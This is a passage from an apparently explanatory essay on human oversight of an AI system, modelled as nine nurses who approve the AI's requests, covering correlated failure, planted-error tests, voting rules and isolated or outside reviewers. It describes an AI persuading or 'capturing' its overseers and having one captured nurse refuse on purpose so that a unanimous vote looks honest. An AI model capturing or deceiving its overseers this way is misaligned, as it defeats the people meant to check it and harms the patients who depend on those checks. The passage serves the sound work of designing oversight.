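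Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. If a nurse needs ten minutes for each request, testing nine nurses on 200 requests would take 300 hours of their combined time. The hospital would also need a comparison group of nurses who have never dealt with the AI, because some requests are hard for everyone. If the nurses who work with the AI share many more errors than the comparison group, the AI or something else about the arrangement is probably making them fail together.

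Planted errors can't reveal a shared cause of failure that hasn't taken effect yet. For example, if the AI has a 1% chance each month of finding an argument that captures every nurse, there is an 89% chance that a year of testing would detect nothing.

The hospital should also be careful with unanimous votes. In the earlier case, half of all requests are good, and an honest nurse approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the AI has captured all nine nurses, who will then approve a particular request whatever its merits. If all nine approve it, the chance that it is good is only 78%. If eight approve and one refuses, the chance is over 99.9%, because the refusal shows that the AI has not captured everyone. An AI that understood this could have one of its captured nurses refuse, so the hospital shouldn't announce that it treats unanimous votes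 with suspicion.

### Keeping some issuers away from the AI

To keep a shared cause from capturing all nine nurses, the hospital could bar three of them from any contact with the AI and from using its tools or summaries. Under majority rule, however, this would achieve almost nothing, since the other six are a majority by themselves.

The hospital would have to give the separate nurses a vote of their own. Suppose a score needs approval from a majority of all nine nurses and from at least two of those three. Even if the AI had a 10% chance of capturing each of the three separately, its chance of capturing enough nurses would fall from 5% to about 0.15%. But nurses who don't know the AI's work make more mistakes about it. If each of the three refuses 20% of good requests, as nurses without contact did in an earlier example, two or more of them will refuse about 10% of good requests.

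Such nurses may also be hard to find and to keep separate. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least once a week. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers not to use language models and showed them the text as an image, so that they couldn't copy it, estimated use fell only from 27.6% to 15.9%. A direct request to avoid the models reduced the essential information in summaries that people seemed to have written themselves. Xu and Malkin found that blocking copying and pasting lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk. A hospital that bans helpful software should expect slower or worse checks, so it should give these nurses more time.

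### Reserve issuers from another institution

Another hospital's nurses have a different employer, different managers and perhaps different software. Pivato (2017) shows in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that a large group can find the right answer despite significant correlation if the average covariance between its members becomes small as the group grows. Adding hospitals that each have their own causes meets this condition, but adding nurses who share the same cause does not.

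Suppose the nine nurses come from three hospitals, and each hospital has a separate 5% chance of a cause that captures all three of its nurses. The nine are then equivalent to 4.6 independent nurses, and the chance of a captured majority falls from 5% to 1.2%. Requiring a majority at each hospital lowers the chance of capture to about 0.02%. If each nurse wrongly refuses 5% of deserved scores, the nurses together refuse about 2.2% of them under that rule.

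The hospitals would have to share patients' records and teach outsiders how each waiting list works. To save money, they could keep the outside nurses in reserve and send them only the requests that the local panel approves unanimously. With an honest panel and the approval rates above, that would be about 7% of requests. But the hospitals would have to pay the reserve nurses to practise between requests. They would also have to keep these nurses from using the AI in the meantime, or the nurses would gradually develop the same weaknesses as the panel they are meant to check.

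The hospitals must not let the AI's developer pay the reserve nurses either, because the nurses would then share a payer, as the rating agencies did. If there is a 1% chance of something that lets the AI capture the nurses at all three hospitals, such as an update that makes it much more persuasive, then its chance of capturing enough nurses is at least 1% under any voting rule.
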